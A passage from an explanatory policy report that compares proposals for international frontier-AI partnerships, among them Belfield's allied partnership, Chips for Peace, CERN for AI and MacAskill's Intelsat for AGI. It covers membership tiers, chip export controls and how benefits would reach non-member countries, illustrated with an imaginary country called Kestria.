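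These provisions address a gap in MAGIC, which proposes no further step if an outsider acquires chips despite the export controls. They also offer a more immediate reward, because countries can use chips for existing models now but would have to wait for a share in MAGIC's future discoveries. But the threat of force would be far less credible against a nuclear-armed state than against a country like Kestria, and the nuclear-armed state is more likely to have the resources for a dangerous project.

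A later proposal relies on economic pressure. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b asks how a coalition could bring others into an agreement like MIRI's without wide support at the start. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to outsiders or to buy AI services from them. If that did not work, they would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and eventually full economic isolation. The ban on buying AI services would affect even a country that made its own chips, if it wanted to sell AI abroad. Members would also lose trade with each further step, so a small coalition would find it much easier to isolate a minor economy than a major one.

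## The US-led allied partnership: tiers set by contribution

An embargo on AI chips works best when the countries that make them take part. In September 2024, Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed building a joint project around those countries. In the US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, the United States, its allies and large Western companies would share the cost of enormous computing clusters and train models as steps toward AGI. The plan includes ways the partnership could absorb rival companies and national projects, but no procedure for admitting more countries.

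The case for pooling money depends on the high cost of training. In 2024, Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, and the chip cluster used for it typically cost about ten times as much. If past trends held, the run alone would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Belfield acknowledges that the case becomes much weaker if better algorithms reduce the need for computing power or if developers learn to train models across many sites. Either change would also make it easier for countries outside the partnership to keep up.

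### Members, votes and the threat to leave

The likely members are liberal democracies allied with the United States. Belfield lists Britain, some European countries such as the Netherlands and France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Most have something the project needs. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate advanced chip manufacturing, Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with the United States, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity. A friendly democracy with little money and none of these resources would have a weak claim to membership.

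Members would have little formal power. Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that depend partly on money, as at the International Monetary Fund. Any of them could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others. Allies could bargain over terms before joining, raise objections later, or withdraw.

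An ally that withdrew would have to leave its share of the machines behind, because the clusters would be in the United States, guarded by US national security agencies. But the partnership would need new money and new chips for each generation of models, roughly every one to two years, and each time the allies would get another chance to bargain.

US allies could also threaten to build their own project, an idea Abecassis and colleagues later developed in detail. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which Belfield thinks could form the core of such a project. With Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity, it might compete with a purely American one. At the least, it would slow the Americans down relative to China.

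Belfield doubts that the allies would carry out this threat. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to end that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons for protection, and Belfield finds both options doubtful. The allies would much prefer to join an American project, but having even a shaky alternative might get them better terms.

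Allies have reason to settle those terms early. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. They had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb. Allied scientists might also find it hard to get into an AI cluster, because many American government facilities employ only US citizens. Belfield writes that the case of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, still causes concern about such projects.

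Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. Belfield counts a project as legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. A project run by several elected governments probably has a better claim to legitimacy than one run by a single company or country. But most of the world's governments would have no say in the partnership, and the ranking does not include a project open to all of them.

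### From a pilot to a near-monopoly

The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. **Agreement.** The governments settle the structure, funding and location. They promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance, because manufacturers will already have sold the current one.
2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model, with careful testing before, during and after the run. Members get access to the model.
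3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, members buy newer chips, build a larger cluster and widen access. They decide afresh whether to pay for each generation.
4. **Absorption.** Remaining private and national projects join, and most of the largest training runs now take place inside the partnership.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** Rival states stay outside but may receive information, and perhaps inspection rights, as reassurance.

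Belfield compares this gradual growth to CERN, which built a series of ever larger particle accelerators. Growing in phases would spare governments from making a single huge bet. The fourth phase matters most to a capable country outside the partnership, because by then the partnership would be nearly as exclusive as MAGIC would be from the start.

### The F-35 programme as a model

Belfield considers the F-35 programme a better guide to membership than CERN, because CERN does mainly scientific work with little military use and can include adversaries. The American company Lockheed Martin leads the F-35 programme, with subcontractors in partner countries. Partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and a partner's tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets access. The United States gets access first and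 gains the most.

Britain, the only partner in the top tier, pledged about $2 billion towards developing the aircraft. Italy and the Netherlands, in the second tier, pledged roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey made up the third tier, and each pledged less than $200 million.

The F-35's eight partner countries together promised less than $5 billion for development, although they also planned to buy aircraft. This is a bad sign for an AI partnership, because Belfield's first reason for including allies is to share costs. Belfield puts the F-35's initial research cost at $400 billion and considers this comparable to the cost of a cluster for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. But that figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet, and development alone cost far less. If allies paid for AI on the same scale, they would hardly reduce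 what the US pays, and Washington might wonder why it should share the results.

An ally that contributes can also lose its place in a tier. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had paid its contribution and its factories were making parts for the aircraft. An ally in an AI partnership could similarly lose access over a dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

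Belfield does not work out what the tiers of an AI partnership would contain. Suppose the partnership costs $400 billion and Kestria, an imaginary country of eight million people, pays $2 billion. That is 0.5% of the total, or $250 per person, and it buys a place in the third tier. Kestria's lens-making firm may bid for contracts but is not guaranteed any. Its hospitals and ministries can use each new model six months after the Americans can. If a better model appears every one to two years, Kestria has the newest one for only half to three-quarters of the time.

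When the partnership replaces its chips, Kestria may also buy a share of the old ones in proportion to its payment. From a cluster of 10 million H100s, it could buy 50,000. Running at 40% of peak speed, these could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 days, but they would need more than 300 years for the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Belfield thinks possible by 2030. Kestria could run and adapt many useful models at home, but if the members expelled it, it could not train a replacement for the partnership's best model.

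### Access by API or by licensed weights

Members could access the partnership's models in two ways. In the first, the partnership would run each model centrally and offer it to users in all member countries through an API. This is the safer option because the weights stay in one place.

Under the second, it would send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. They could adapt the model to local needs and offer their own API at home. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors monitor the power stations for diverted fuel, and they would similarly monitor the licensed organisations in case one copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

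A small member would probably prefer the weights, because it would still have a working copy if it fell out with Washington. The partnership might therefore reserve weights for its top tier. In both versions, access goes to users in member countries. Belfield does not say whether a hospital in a non-member country could buy access.

Even close allies cannot assume that the United States will share its computing power. The American Genesis programme sets up cooperative research agreements for American industry. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the US government should extend these agreements to Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact.

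### How chips would keep outsiders out

Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to it alone for a set period, but the partnership would not forbid anyone to train a frontier model. Once it had trained a model on the chips, it could sell them to licensed organisations in member countries. A company that refused to join could still build smaller models or develop products from the partnership's models. Belfield does not include non-member countries in these resales.

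A wider treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would limit which countries could import advanced chips. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would write the safeguards for AI. Members of the agreement would sell state-of-the-art chips in large quantities only to countries that regulated frontier AI at home in line with those safeguards and kept track of their advanced chips. Belfield suggests that membership of the agreement might also be a condition for joining the partnership.

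The certificate resembles the one that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It also offers a way back, because members could reassess a country that began to comply. However, it is not clear who would decide whether the country complied. The agency would shape the safeguards and help to monitor them, but Belfield leaves the reassessment to the participating states, so a government that had passed every inspection might still have to persuade its rivals.

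The treaty and the partnership are also in tension. The treaty would allow a certified country outside the partnership to import the newest chips, but if chipmakers had agreed to sell those chips only to the partnership, this permission would be of little use until the next generation came out.

The agreement would develop from existing American and allied export controls in four steps:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a register records its owners. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
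- Every holder takes responsibility for the chips in its possession, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build controls into the chips.
- Members stop selling large quantities to countries that do not take part in the IAIA.

The third step could change an outsider's position the most. How quickly a chip responds to a signal could show where it is. The chip could also require regular electronic approval from another party, and slow down or stop without it. Belfield presents this as a defence against smuggling, but it would also let another party disable chips that a country had legally bought. A milder control would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join them into a large cluster. Exporters could sell these limited chips to countries that could not get ordinary ones, letting those countries run AI but not train a frontier model.

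Belfield gives several reasons why the scheme could work. Only five producers would have to cooperate: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Outsiders would gain little from stockpiling because chips become outdated within a few years. The controls would also spare ordinary computing, since advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

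But a ban gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, design their own or find methods that need fewer of them. The ban could also seem as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular to resent the ban, because they import many AI chips and did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI in 2024. However, Belfield argues that American export controls already affect the whole world market and are likely to continue with or without the agreement.

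The United States soon tried sorting countries into tiers itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to some countries and capped shipments to others. Turkel describes this policy in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* and objects that controls should constrain adversaries and leave allies alone. When the Trump administration was planning a replacement, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised it to keep some form of country tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better. Carnegie also suggested using chips to strike deals with countries that had not taken sides between the great powers.

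Poland did not receive the best treatment even though it belongs to NATO, so an alliance with the United States was not enough. A certificate based on regulation might be fairer to such countries because it would give them a test they could pass. But the United States would have to accept the result even when it disagreed with its own judgement of which countries are its friends.

### What the Global South could bargain with

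Belfield discusses benefits for countries outside the partnership mainly in a footnote that mentions the Global South, a loose term for poorer and formerly colonised countries. Belfield first argues on moral grounds that everyone should share in the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. But many international agreements look more like deals, and Belfield also asks what poorer countries might offer in return.

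One precedent is the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources, such as plants used to develop medicines, receive a share of the benefits. For AI, the equivalent resource might be training data. In another possible exchange, rich countries would pay for safety precautions in poor ones, because misuse of AI there could also harm rich countries, just as an escaped pathogen could.

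The safety argument seems the stronger of the two. Developers have already copied much of the world's public data, and a government can hardly take it back, whereas precautions need the government's continuing cooperation. Belfield proposes no terms and says that the Global South's bargaining power needs more research. The IAIA would have a mandate to promote access and benefit sharing, so a country outside the partnership might receive something through the agency, though how much it would receive and who would pay remain open.

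### Three other offers from 2024

Three American texts from the same year go further in stating what other countries should receive and what they would have to do for it. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, describes a club of states without a joint laboratory. Private companies would continue to build the models. To get benefits, a country would normally join and take on three commitments:

- regulate frontier AI at home to shared safety standards
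- contribute to benefit sharing, if it stands to gain the most from AI
- help to keep high-risk AI away from countries outside the club

Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help shape the whole agreement from the start. He also wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, which would protect small members more than Belfield's consultations would.

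The benefits must be generous enough to attract members, but a country must not be able to collect them and then leave with the chips or weights. This favours services that the club can cut off. O'Keefe accepts that members who break the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. He suggests that most states willing to keep the commitments should be able to join, but leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

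Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, asks for less. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence in a project that would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. Democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would form an inner alliance. A broader group, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, each country would have to:

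- refrain from building superintelligence itself
- make commitments about the safe deployment of AI
- accept limits on uses that could be both civilian and military

A country could meet these conditions without changing its political system or gaining a vote. The promise not to attack would be hard to enforce, however, because the countries receiving it would have given up the only weapon that could match the alliance's. They might also get some of the benefits without a deal, since Aschenbrenner expects developers to keep releasing open models that are a couple of years behind the best.

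Aschenbrenner models the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without mutual consent. A similar AI alliance would give members a veto over the use of superintelligence, which is far more than Belfield offers them. But the United States excluded Britain from their nuclear partnership after the war, so the veto would need to remain in force after the emergency ended.

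Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would gain a lead by controlling the supply of chips, then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries on the condition that they support its strategy for promoting democracy.

Amodei has since made the conditions more detailed and applied them to the democracies too. His central demand in a January 2026 essay, according to The Decoder, was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic rivals. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes this a condition of membership, requiring members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and help keep chips from adversaries. Countries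 that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

The essay is less clear about neutral countries. Amodei proposes in one sentence to deny the AI supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another to deny it only to adversaries. A country that had merely not joined would lose its chip imports under the first version but might keep them under the second. He says that staying out should become less and less attractive, which suggests the first version. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls, because they would hold back some of its competitors.

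Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, attributes the "entente" strategy to Amodei and the research organisation RAND, and calls it fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which funded Belfield's paper. An article in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

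The four proposals would treat Saudi Arabia, a rich monarchy that imports many AI chips, quite differently. Under Belfield's plan, it could not expect to join the partnership but could buy chips once its regulation passed. Aschenbrenner would offer it benefits if it gave up any superintelligence project and accepted the safety limits. O'Keefe would first have to decide whether to admit non-democracies. Amodei's coalition would admit it only if it also changed how its police and intelligence services could use AI, and the Saudi government might decide that access to better models was not worth these changes.

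## Partnerships of mid-sized powers without the United States and China

In an American-led project, allies would depend on Washington for their membership and their access to the models. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that mid-sized countries build frontier AI without the United States or China. The two countries outside the project would then be far stronger than its members.

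In October 2025, by one estimate, American machines had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Chinese machines to 231,000. The other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, less than a thirteenth of the American total.

According to the paper, a country this far behind can either buy foreign AI and become dependent, or hold back and become weak. A foreign supplier can keep its best models for itself and decide which values go into the rest. Companies can at least change suppliers, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or a public hospital that runs on foreign AI. A note adds a third and worse outcome, in which countries without frontier AI are shut out of whole industries, whatever they are willing to pay.

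Proposals for these partnerships describe two cheaper alternatives as inadequate. A country could use open models, whose weights anyone can download, but these trail the best closed models by months and may come with restrictions. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military uses. Countries could also each back a national company, but they would then pay separately for much the same work.

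Pooling suits AI because training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. The paper projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries sharing that cost equally would pay $660 million each, and each could then pay for its own use of the model. The chips would cost much more, an estimated $20.6 billion for a leading cluster.

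The partnership would not ban anyone else from training large models, so the United States and China would lose no rights, but they might lose customers and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in other countries, and the partnership would try to "call home" many of them. But the count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so it is a poor guide to how many of these potential recruits would join.

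The United States would also control much of what the project needs. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The proposal acknowledges that such plans assume continued access to hardware that comes largely from American companies. Washington could therefore delay the partnership by refusing to export chips.

### The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

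Seven months after the proposal, the US government showed how quickly it could end foreign access to American AI. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026).

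The order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited public version. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

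Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the government had cited national security but never explained its decision. The government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

The episode strongly supports one part of the case against dependency, which is that even governments an American company had accepted as partners could lose a model almost overnight. It is weaker evidence that Washington would use access to extract concessions, since the stated reason was security and the controls lasted less than three weeks. The damage would also have depended on how a country used the model. In the invented country of Kestria, hospitals using an older model would have noticed nothing, but a cyber-defence agency that had reorganised its work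 around Mythos could have spent up to 19 days without its main tool.

A partnership that ran its own model on its own machines would be safe from an order like this one. An American ban on chip exports would hurt it more slowly, because the existing model would keep working while the next one fell behind schedule. But if the chips contained remote controls of the kind Belfield describes, those controls could disable machines that members had already bought. Abecassis and colleagues also propose that the partnership avoid computing power located in non-member states or owned by foreigners, although it might have to rent some at first.

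Days after the order, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. If the United States decides which countries to trust, such a scheme could make access steadier for its chosen allies. But they could still lose access if the United States changed its mind, since the fifteen countries that lost Mythos had also been partners.

### Founders, research partners and everyone else

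Abecassis and colleagues intend the partnership for bridge powers, so countries with too much or too little AI capacity could not join. The United States and China have too much, and most countries probably have too little. Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss whether China could join later. They also set no minimum capacity and name no founders, so the first governments to sign would decide the minimum.

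The paper's one sentence on tiers allows for "flexible participation models" that would protect the core members' autonomy and account for security risks. The paper also suggests that members regularly share research findings, but it does not specify whether research partners, which would be less involved than founders, count as members.

A note offers a possible rule, based on how countries pay for CERN. Each country would contribute money, computing power, data or talent, and its access and licensing rights would depend on the size of its contribution. This would work better for benefits that can be divided. A country that paid 1% of the costs could get 1% of the computing time, but it would either get a copy of a model's weights or not, so the founders would have to decide how large a contribution earned one.

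The proposal urges governments to act quickly because those that develop AI late risk lasting weakness. Yet it includes no procedure for a country that applies to the partnership late. The founders might ask such a country to pay part of the earlier costs, including the cost of failed experiments, or offer it a research partnership instead. They would also choose the voting rules, since the proposal asks only for quick decisions and for a leadership that works independently under the members' oversight.

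### Can members gain an advantage while outsiders benefit?

Abecassis and colleagues say the partnership would give members an advantage over countries that stay out, but they also think it could become a global public good that helps people beyond its membership. This wider benefit would come only from the partnership's example. By proving that countries can solve hard technical problems together, it would encourage responsible AI development elsewhere, so outsiders could benefit without using its models.

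Whether outsiders could use the models would depend on which of three release options the founders chose, or how they combined them.

Under central deployment, one body would run the models and give members access. This would give members the largest advantage, because a non-member such as Kestria could use the models only if members agreed to sell it access. Kestria might still benefit from published safety research, or from lower prices if American companies had to compete with a new supplier, but outsiders would gain little from either.

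For illustration, the paper assumes that the partnership would license its models. Members would get cheap, guaranteed access, and outsiders might buy licences at a higher price. Kestria would then have another supplier if Washington cut it off. A licence that included the weights would protect Kestria better than API access, because the partnership could refuse it the next model but could not easily take back the current one.

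If the models were released openly, anyone could download them, including companies in the United States and China. Outsiders would gain the most, and members would lose their advantage in access. Members would still have trained researchers, new data centres and a say in which languages the models handled well. But Kestria's finance minister could reasonably ask why the country should pay for a model it would get free. If enough governments thought the same way, nobody would pay for the training.

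The founders could try to keep both benefits by giving members each model six months before releasing it to everyone. That might work while the models were fairly safe. However, the paper predicts that security agencies in the leading AI states will oppose releasing open models as these become more dangerous. The partnership's members would probably face the same pressure at home. Outsiders could then lose access just as the models became most useful to them.

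### An AI company and a European laboratory

Two proposals from earlier in 2025 answer some of these questions, but they differ on what kind of organisation could succeed. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers combine their existing national efforts in a "Public AI Company". It names ten countries: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Others could also take part.

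Each country would take part through at least one "national entity", which could be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The entity would need support from top politicians and frontier ability in at least one part of the AI stack, the chain of resources and skills behind a finished AI product. It is unclear whether Kestria would qualify, because its lens firm is important to chipmaking but does not build AI.

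The shared company would coordinate the models' initial training and offer a single API. National entities would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these entities to national airlines, which own and fly the aircraft that Airbus makes.

The proposal has no membership tiers and no procedure for joining later. The company would start with four laboratories, or even two, so most of the ten countries would probably join later. The proposal also rules out permanent national quotas for contributions, so the division of work could change, which could help newcomers. Countries that never joined could still be customers, because the company would have to sell worldwide to compete.

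Two months later, in an article that the Dhaka Courier reprinted, Taylor and Tan (2025) wrote that the shared laboratory would train a family of open-source models. Countries outside the partnership might therefore get the basic models free. National entities could then earn money by adapting and running the models, which would give a country a reason to take part even if it could download them without paying.

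In *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint written for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) prefer a publicly controlled European laboratory. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The founders would be countries of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The blueprint includes founders from outside the EU partly to set a precedent for later applicants.

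The proposal has two classes of membership, similar to those at CERN. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would contribute money, but full members would pay much more. Both might also have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

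To join later, a country would work with an existing member, its "champion", before all the members voted. Changing the rules for expansion could require a supermajority of the founders as well as one of all full members, which would give the founders extra control. If every eligible European state joined at the start, there would be 33 founders, including Canada. The proposal leaves the threshold to negotiation, but if it were two-thirds and each founder had one vote, any 12 founders could block a change that every later member supported.

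A country's legal ties to the EU could also affect how easily it can join. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has this form, and non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom take part in it through their association with EU research programmes. A country without such an association might have to negotiate one before joining.

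The laboratory could suspend a member country's votes or restrict its access to sensitive technology. It could expel a member for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission. The proposal does not describe how an expelled country could return.

They are clearer than Abecassis and colleagues about releasing models. The laboratory would at first make its models open source. When models became too dangerous for that, it would license their weights to qualified companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself. An outsider might therefore get early models for free but later have to buy access that the laboratory could end.

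Tan and colleagues doubt that research consortia, including the proposed CERN for AI, can compete with frontier companies, arguing that they have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. Commercial companies have trouble too. In mid-2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. If a joint model attracted as few users as Mistral's chatbot, countries outside the partnership would lose little by not having access to it.

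### What governments have done so far

Companies in mid-sized countries have started to combine. In April 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) linked a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha to a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese AI. France, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are also trying to build "sovereign" systems. A deal between two companies can pool talent and money, but it does not create a treaty that a third country could join.

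The European Commission has announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations thinks that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs and calls for a large research centre instead.

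Interest in cooperation grew after the June order. When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Europe in September, McElroy's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) suggested that the search for a way around American AI policy was guiding his trip. That month, Stanciuc reported a statement by 21 countries and the European Commission on testing and oversight, not a joint laboratory. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still urged Britain to help advance cooperation.

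The European Future AI Lab, which seven countries plan to open in 2027, goes further than any of these steps. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues think a CERN for AI would need in its first three years. Other governments will want to know whether they can join the lab, collaborate on its research or only buy what it makes.

Even a much larger partnership would spend far less than American companies. Five of them are expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, according to a September 2026 article from Brookings. The European computing projects that Abecassis and colleagues would pool are worth more than €20 billion. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending and recommends that they concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and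 control matter more than cost. Abecassis and colleagues also see a market for reliable AI, but they think that only frontier models would free members from having to choose between dependency and weakness.

Winter-Levy suggests that governments could instead look for a point in the AI supply chain where the United States depends on them, and use it to protect their access to the best models. This would be most valuable if AI advanced quickly and those models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access. Kestria's lens firm might therefore protect the country better as a bargaining tool than as a contribution to a joint project. A country without such a firm would have much less to bargain with, and it might also lack the AI talent or computing power to count as a bridge power.

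## Intelsat for AGI: founders, later members and non-members in good standing

Intelsat for AGI, which the philosopher William MacAskill set out for Forethought in January 2026, covers outsiders in more detail than the other designs do. It includes a draft treaty in plain English. A country with no chipmaking firm and little computing power has little to offer a partnership of mid-sized powers, but under this plan it could still earn a share of the profits by keeping its own training runs small.

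The United States would run the project day to day. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Countries outside the project would also gain from it, so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy or race. MacAskill adds that sharing the gains would be fairer and would improve people's lives.

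### Four classes of country

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Ideally, a few democracies would first agree among themselves so that they could bargain with the United States as a group. Other countries would be invited after the deal was made.

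MacAskill calls this group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single country making every decision.

Later members would buy equity in the project and promise to keep its rules. The European Union, as a bloc, and companies worth more than $1 trillion would also be invited. Letting companies invest would raise more money and might reduce their opposition.

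Countries that did not join would be either in good standing or cut off from all trade related to AI.

| Class | Duties | Votes | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Invest in proportion to equity; get approval for training above 10²⁷ FLOP; keep the project's other agreements | 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight together | Everything that later members get, plus the project's data centres, access to kill switches and a part of the encrypted weights |
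| Later members (countries) | Buy equity; keep the same training limit and other agreements | In proportion to the equity they buy | Everything that non-members in good standing get, plus profits in proportion to investment and the right to buy frontier chips |
| Later members (companies and individuals) | Buy equity | None | Profits in proportion to investment |
| Non-members in good standing | Do no unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP; do not attack members | Unclear | A share of a 10% reserve, API access, trade in AI products, promises about sovereignty and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources |
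| Countries not in good standing | None | None | None, and no AI-related trade |

The largest difference between a member and a non-member in good standing is that only the member could buy frontier chips. MacAskill's example of a frontier chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, so a non-member could not buy even a chip that is now four years old. It could use the project's AI over a network but could hardly build large data centres of its own. Elsewhere, however, MacAskill proposes that chipmaking countries promise to withhold supplies only from countries that are not in good standing, which would let other non-members buy the chips. The treaty would have to settle which rule applied.

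Members and non-members differ much less in their duties than in their benefits, because both must keep to the same training limit. A member also has to contribute money, goods or services, but MacAskill sets no minimum. Kestria, with eight million people, might therefore buy a token amount of equity to gain the right to import chips. If that were allowed, few governments would have a reason to stay outside, except those unwilling to promise in advance to keep all the project's other agreements. The founders would probably set a minimum price.

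### What a share of the reserve would be worth

The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%, an average of just under 2% each. The project sells 23% to later members in stages, which helps to pay for successive training runs. The last 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half according to population.

If 190 countries with eight billion people were in good standing, Kestria's share would be:

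- **Equal half:** 5% ÷ 190 = 0.0263%
- **Population half:** 5% × 8 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.005%
- **Total:** about 0.031%

If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and paid all of it out, Kestria would receive about $313 million, or $39 per person. The calculation includes members as well as non-members, since Forethought's proposal would give members every benefit that non-members receive. Leaving out the nine founders would raise Kestria's share only from 0.031% to 0.033%.

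Because half the reserve would be divided equally among countries regardless of population, very small countries would get far more per person than large ones. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get roughly $26,000 per person from the same profit. India would get $9.3 billion, or 0.93% of the total, but only $6.40 per person. An equal split may help win over many governments, but it does much less for people in poorer countries with large populations.

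Buying influence would cost far more than $39 per person. A country must contribute more than 1% of the total investment to get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount, Kestria would have to pay over $10 billion for a seat, or $1,250 per person. The equity for sale would allow about two dozen such seats at most, and fewer if companies bought some of it. The eight smaller founders would share 15%, so the average one would qualify, but New Zealand might not if they divided it according to the size of their economies.

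Other benefits are harder to value. The summary of the plan offers non-members "cheap restricted API access", but the draft treaty only lets them buy access to models that the project has chosen to open, and it does not state a price. The summary also promises them equity, while the treaty promises a fraction of the profits, which need not come with any ownership. A "fair share" of newly valuable resources could be worth more than all the other benefits if, for example, AI made it profitable to mine minerals in space. But MacAskill does not define the resources or say who would judge what was fair.

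It is also unclear what would happen to the share of a country that lost its good standing. If the remaining countries divided it, members would make money by finding others in breach, and the gain from a share like India's 0.93% would be noticeable.

### Who could pass a major decision

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52%. The major decisions need two-thirds. They cover:

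- which company builds the AI, and limits on the values it may have
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to hand the technology to private companies
- whether to exclude a would-be member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcement and amendments to the treaty

If every share carries a vote, the nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need. Later members could therefore never block anything all nine agreed on, even if every other holder voted with them.

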